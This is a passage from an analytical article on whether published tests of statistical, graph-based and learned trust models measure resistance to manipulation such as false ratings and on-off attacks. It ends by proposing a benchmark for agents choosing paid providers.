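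## Do the published tests measure resistance to manipulation?

Arithmetic can show how one con-man affects one trust rule, but researchers need experiments to find out how a trust score holds up across a whole network. Most experiments on learned models use a few sets of human ratings, attacks written in advance, and averages over thousands of predictions. All three choices limit how much the results can help resolve the dispute between statistical, graph-based and learned models.

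### Ratings by people

The TrustGuard and DGTEN tests use ratings by human traders on the two Bitcoin markets. The CAT tests use Epinions, Ciao and CiaoDVD, three data sets from consumer review sites. None of these data sets records the dealings of autonomous agents.

*Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (Butt, 2026) reports that the average Bitcoin-OTC user received six ratings, but the median user received only two. A detector that looks only at each user's own record can't do well with two ratings. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are attackers, and that honest users get a good rating 90% of the time and attackers 70% of the time. Flagging everyone with at least one bad rating catches 102 attackers and wrongly flags 152 honest users, for an F1 score of 0.45. Flagging only users with two bad ratings gives 0.16, and flagging everyone gives 0.33, so 0.45 is the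 best possible score. Butt calculates nearly the same ceiling, 0.451, for attackers of this kind. With 20 ratings per user, the best score in the example would be 0.79.

This ceiling applies to models that score an agent only from its own record, as the Beta score does. Graph-based and learned models can also use the ratings around an agent, which gives them an advantage when data are sparse. That advantage might shrink in a busier network, and networks of software agents could be much busier. The x402 payments in the Anduin data averaged about 420,000 a day, 12 times the total number of ratings Bitcoin-OTC collected in five years, although a payment is less informative than a rating.

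### Strangers as distrust

All three review-site data sets contain only trust links, so Wang and colleagues used random unlinked pairs of users as examples of distrust, a common method called negative sampling. On Epinions, the 311,158 trust links cover about 0.4% of the 84 million possible pairs, so nearly all the "distrusted" pairs had probably never come across each other.

A model that separates links from such pairs has learned who tends to connect with whom. If a fraudster has 500 followers and an honest newcomer has none, the model will do well on the test by predicting that the fraudster gains more followers, and nothing in the data marks this as a mistake. Wang and colleagues describe the task as link prediction. The trust links in Ciao and CiaoDVD also have no dates, so the researchers split them at random, and a model can train on later links to predict earlier ones.

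The Bitcoin markets record distrust, but not which ratings are false or which users are attackers. Researchers can take labels from the market itself or add their own attackers. On Bitcoin-Alpha, Butt's detector has an AUC of 0.999 on labels based on the market's founder, so it almost always ranks an untrustworthy user as more suspicious than an honest one. Its AUC is 0.796 on eight attacks that Butt added to the same market. If the founder labels come from the market's own ratings, a detector that uses those ratings should recover them easily.

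### What an average can miss

The robustness figures for TrustGuard, DGTEN and CAT are averages over all the test pairs, but an attacker usually cares about only a few pairs. Suppose a test set has 9,000 trust ratings and 1,000 distrust ratings, and a model makes errors at about TrustGuard's rates. Eight of the distrust ratings come from customers whom one seller cheated, and the model correctly predicts six of them. The seller then buys false praise, and the model predicts trust for all eight.

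| Measure | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 25% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 89.10% | 89.04% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.695 | 0.692 |
| MCC | 0.392 | 0.387 |

The seller gets everything it paid for, and the MCC falls by about 1%.

CAT's measure, the mean reciprocal rank, is even less sensitive to some attacks. A genuine link's score falls by 0.5 when it slips from first place to second, but by only 0.09 when it slips from tenth to hundredth. An attack that pushes a little-known honest user down the ranking therefore barely changes the average. An attack that promotes a cheat also barely changes it, because each genuine link is ranked against 100 random unlinked pairs, and any one of the 9,163 Epinions users is the trustee in only about 1% of these rankings.

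Averages over rare events are also noisy. TrustGuard's filter improved the MCC by 5% to 7%. If Bitcoin-Alpha's 1,536 distrust ratings were spread evenly over ten snapshots, each would contain about 154, and a model with TrustGuard's error rates could raise its MCC by 7% by classifying five more of them correctly. Wang and colleagues left newcomers out of TrustGuard's attack tests because so few test ratings involved them that the results might be random. In the CAT tests, TrustGuard and CAT lost the most accuracy under attack on newcomers.

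### Simple models as a yardstick

A complicated model's score means little without a simple model's score on the same test. The CAT study included a simple baseline called Linear, which uses only weighted sums of each user's features. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank on clean Epinions data after training on the earliest 70% or 80% of the trust links.

| Model | Known users, 70% | Known users, 80% | New users, 70% | New users, 80% |
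|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.387 | 0.362 | 0.252 | 0.268 |
| Guardian | 0.310 | 0.498 | 0.150 | 0.166 |
| TrustGuard | 0.496 | 0.539 | 0.257 | 0.263 |
| CAT | 0.603 | 0.678 | 0.408 | 0.399 |

For known users, Linear beats Guardian on one split and loses badly on the other. The ranking also depends on the measure, since Guardian has the higher AUC (0.923 against 0.887) on the split that Linear wins. For new users, Linear beats Guardian on both splits and roughly ties with TrustGuard. Linear may beat Guardian here partly because its features come from random walks that pass through products as well as users, while Guardian was built for networks of users alone. CAT leads in every comparison in the table. But Wang and colleagues didn't attack Linear, so it is unknown whether CAT also resists poisoned ratings better than a simple model.

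*TAS-GNN* (2026) gives evidence that more complex models do better. On Bitcoin-Alpha, a rule that flags the users with the lowest 5% of average ratings had an AUC of 0.527, barely better than chance, and BadRank, a link-based rule, had 0.578. Six GNNs scored between 0.676 and 0.927. The paper attributes the gap to fraudsters keeping up their averages by trading with accomplices. However, the comparison leaves out the Beta score and EigenTrust, even though EigenTrust was designed to handle groups of accomplices.

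Butt found that a moving average, a simpler method that works like a forgetting factor, beat the usual version of CUSUM on several attacks. CUSUM, a technique from industrial quality control, adds up evidence of a change and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The usual version assumes that measurements follow a bell curve, but on Bitcoin-OTC, where traders can give any whole number from −10 to 10, 56% of the ratings are exactly 1.

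Butt's own version counts each rating as either good or bad. A bad rating adds 1.10 to the total, a good one subtracts 0.25, and an alarm goes off when the total reaches 3. After an alarm, bad ratings count six times as much as good ones. Averaged over the eight attacks, this version had an AUC of 0.749, compared with 0.704 for the moving average. But a user needs at least three bad ratings to set off the alarm, and the median user has only two ratings in all, so for that user the method is the same as the moving average.

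### Scripts and attackers that answer back

Scripted attacks make experiments easy to repeat. The TrustGuard script caps the number of false ratings per target because Wang and colleagues expected a larger number to be conspicuous. Usman and Lee reuse this script for DGTEN and argue that a model that withstands the basic attacks will also block most more elaborate ones. The CAT study is evidence against this, since the attack designed for CAT did more damage than the script.

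Some scripted attacks are also unrealistically slow. In the on-off tests on the Bitcoin markets, the attackers switch only once per six-month snapshot. If an attacker switched every week, both phases would fall into the same snapshot. Usman and Lee acknowledge that long snapshots obscure rapid on-off attacks.

A scripted attack also depends on assumptions about how honest users will react. Butt specified bad-mouthing attackers that should receive good ratings 85% of the time, but the simulated honest users noticed their mediocre work and marked them down, so the actual rate was about 50%. This raised the best possible F1 score for that attack from 0.33 to 0.41. If real users were less observant, the same attackers would be harder to find.

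*Tuning Evidence-Based Trust Models* (Staab and Engel, 2009) proposes treating the choice of settings as a game. The trustor picks its settings first, then the attacker studies them and picks its best reply. The trustor should therefore choose the settings that leave it best off after that reply.

Their example is a computer that sends out batches of 100 jobs and hides test jobs with known answers among them. It keeps a Beta score for each worker, with a forgetting factor, and gives trusted workers fewer tests. It throws away any batch with an estimated error rate above 10%. Staab and Engel tuned it as follows:

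1. Fix the forgetting factor and a second setting that governs how the computer picks workers.
2. Create attackers with random strategies, drawn from six patterns such as a constant error rate or a long honest spell followed by one bad batch.
3. Let them play. Combine and slightly change the strategies that earn the most, and repeat until their earnings stop rising.
4. Record how well the computer does against the winning strategy.
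5. Repeat for other settings and keep the best.

The long honest spell followed by a bad batch was the best reply 43% of the time, more than twice as often as any other pattern. The best settings multiplied old evidence by 0.6 each round and gave the computer a payoff of 83.0, compared with 100 for 100 correct results without any tests. Two of the poorer settings gave 80.9 and 81.7. The gap is small because every batch contains at least five test jobs, a minimum that Staab and Engel chose so that no attacker could do serious harm. They also searched only six patterns, and all the attackers in a game used the same one.

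An operator that tunes its model against a known script, as Usman and Lee did with DGTEN's similarity threshold, gets a more flattering result.

### Measuring how a reputation moves

Most published tests still use a list of attacks. Zhang and colleagues (2026), for example, took MiniRep's attacks partly from a 2009 survey by Hoffman and colleagues and partly from software testing, where engineers plant small errors in programs. In *Reputation Dynamics and Convergence* (2009), Hazard and Singh suggested replacing the list with a trustee that does whatever benefits it most.

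They reduce each trust model to two functions. One gives the trustee's next score after a good or bad act, and the other gives the payment it can expect at that score. A program tries every sequence of good and bad acts up to a certain length, finds the most profitable one and records where the score goes. A good model should then have four properties:

- Monotonicity: better partners end up with higher scores.
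- Accuracy: from any starting point, the next score is already close to the final one.
- Convergence: a score near its final value settles there quickly.
- Unambiguity: each trustee has only one final score, whatever others first believed about it.

When payments were proportional to the score, the Beta score did badly. Each dealing closed only about 10% of the remaining gap between a trustee's score and its final value, so closing 90% of the gap took 22 dealings. Worse, all the trustees stopped doing good work and their scores drifted towards the minimum, so the scores no longer distinguished them.

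Suppose a trustee has five good acts and five bad ones. Under the formula Hazard and Singh use, another good act gives it a score of 0.50 and a bad act gives 0.42. If payment is proportional to the score and a perfect score earns 18 per dealing, the good act makes the next payment 1.5 higher than the bad act would. If the trustee values each later dealing at 80% of the one before, that gain is worth at most 7.5 in total, so the trustee loses by doing a good act that costs 10.

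The Beta score did distinguish trustees when payments rose steeply at low scores and then levelled off. It can therefore pass or fail depending on how the market rewards reputation, and lists of attacks rarely vary those rewards. The best results came from a model that estimates how patient a trustee is. Hazard had proposed a version of this model, and Hazard and Singh note that its design suits the situation they tested.

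Hazard and Singh expect models with poor accuracy to be vulnerable to sellers that cheat on expensive items or return under new accounts. In their tests, TRAVOS had about half the Beta score's error, but in Kerr and Cohen's simulated market both kinds of cheat earned more against TRAVOS. The two studies modelled different markets, but a good result on Hazard and Singh's measures is still weak evidence that a model will protect buyers' money.

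The method also assumes that raters tell the truth, so it covers on-off and delayed attacks but not poisoned ratings. It also takes a lot of computation. For a trustee that values each later dealing at 80% of the one before, the program has to try 16,384 sequences, and at 90% it has to try 537 million. If a GNN replaced the formula, the program would have to recompute the network's scores along each sequence.

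### Has anyone compared all three families?

A brief search found no study that runs statistical, graph-based and learned trust models on the same data under the same attacks. *Decentralized Trust Management* (2019) comes closest, testing the Beta score and EigenTrust against the same six kinds of attacker. EigenTrust stopped the two simplest attacks and the Beta score did not. The paper concludes that both methods make inadequate use of direct evidence against better-disguised attackers.

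*A generic trust framework for large-scale open systems using machine learning* (Liu, Tredan and Datta, 2011) compared learned classifiers with older trust models. In its framework, a buyer learns from its own past purchases which features of a deal, such as the price or the number of items the seller has sold, went with good outcomes. On real auction data, the classifiers did better than the older models, especially when the seller's record was short or inaccurate. In simulations, they also did well when raters were unreliable.

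A seller can look up what honest sellers charge and copy them, although Liu and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily fake the right features because they don't know the trustor's past purchases. The study also compares methods that use different information, but Liu and colleagues say the comparison is useful only for checking that their method works. A trustor that ignores raters can't be fooled by them, whether or not it uses machine learning.

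Recent GNN studies mostly compare GNNs with one another. Wang and colleagues point out that Guardian had already outperformed three types of older method, but those tests involved no attacks. The simulation of three reinforcement learners on a blockchain network also compared them only with each other. MiniRep was tested against the Beta score and a simplified EigenTrust under the same attacks, but the agents did not rate one another, so the attackers had no ratings to poison.

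As Butt notes, TrustGuard and TrustGNN predict how one user will rate another, while a fraud detector has to detect changes in an agent's behavior. A model can predict ratings very well and still miss those changes.

### A test that could decide

To compare the families fairly, an experimenter could give every method the same decision, which is to pick one of several providers for a paid job. The test would need these parts:

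1. Jobs with checkable results, such as the maths and programming tasks in the MiniRep tests, done by agents that also rate one another. Some agents should have two past ratings and others hundreds, and honest agents should sometimes fail.
2. A full range of methods: the Beta score with and without forgetting, TRAVOS, EigenTrust with pre-trusted agents, maximum flow, a GNN, a linear model and a random choice. Their operators would have to fix all settings before the attack.
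3. Attackers with a fixed budget in dollars, who know which method they face and search for the most profitable attack on it. They could buy ratings, create identities, do honest work first or time their cheating.
4. Results in money: what the attackers earn, what the buyers lose, and how much work honest newcomers get.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* provides a standard for judging the results. Each identity should have limited influence on a score, and manipulating a score should cost more than the attacker can gain from it. If an attacker must spend $300 to win a buyer's trust, the score protects that buyer on a $50 job but not on a $1,000 one. Experimenters could report this break-even point for every method, along with the share of honest newcomers the method turns away.

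The attackers' search may miss the best attack, which would bias the test in favor of learned models. Maximum flow has a proven limit on a group's score, so a failed search adds little to the evidence that it resists manipulation. A failed search against a GNN may only mean that the attackers stopped too early. The experimenter could reduce this bias by publishing the trained model and paying outsiders for any attack that earns more than those already found.
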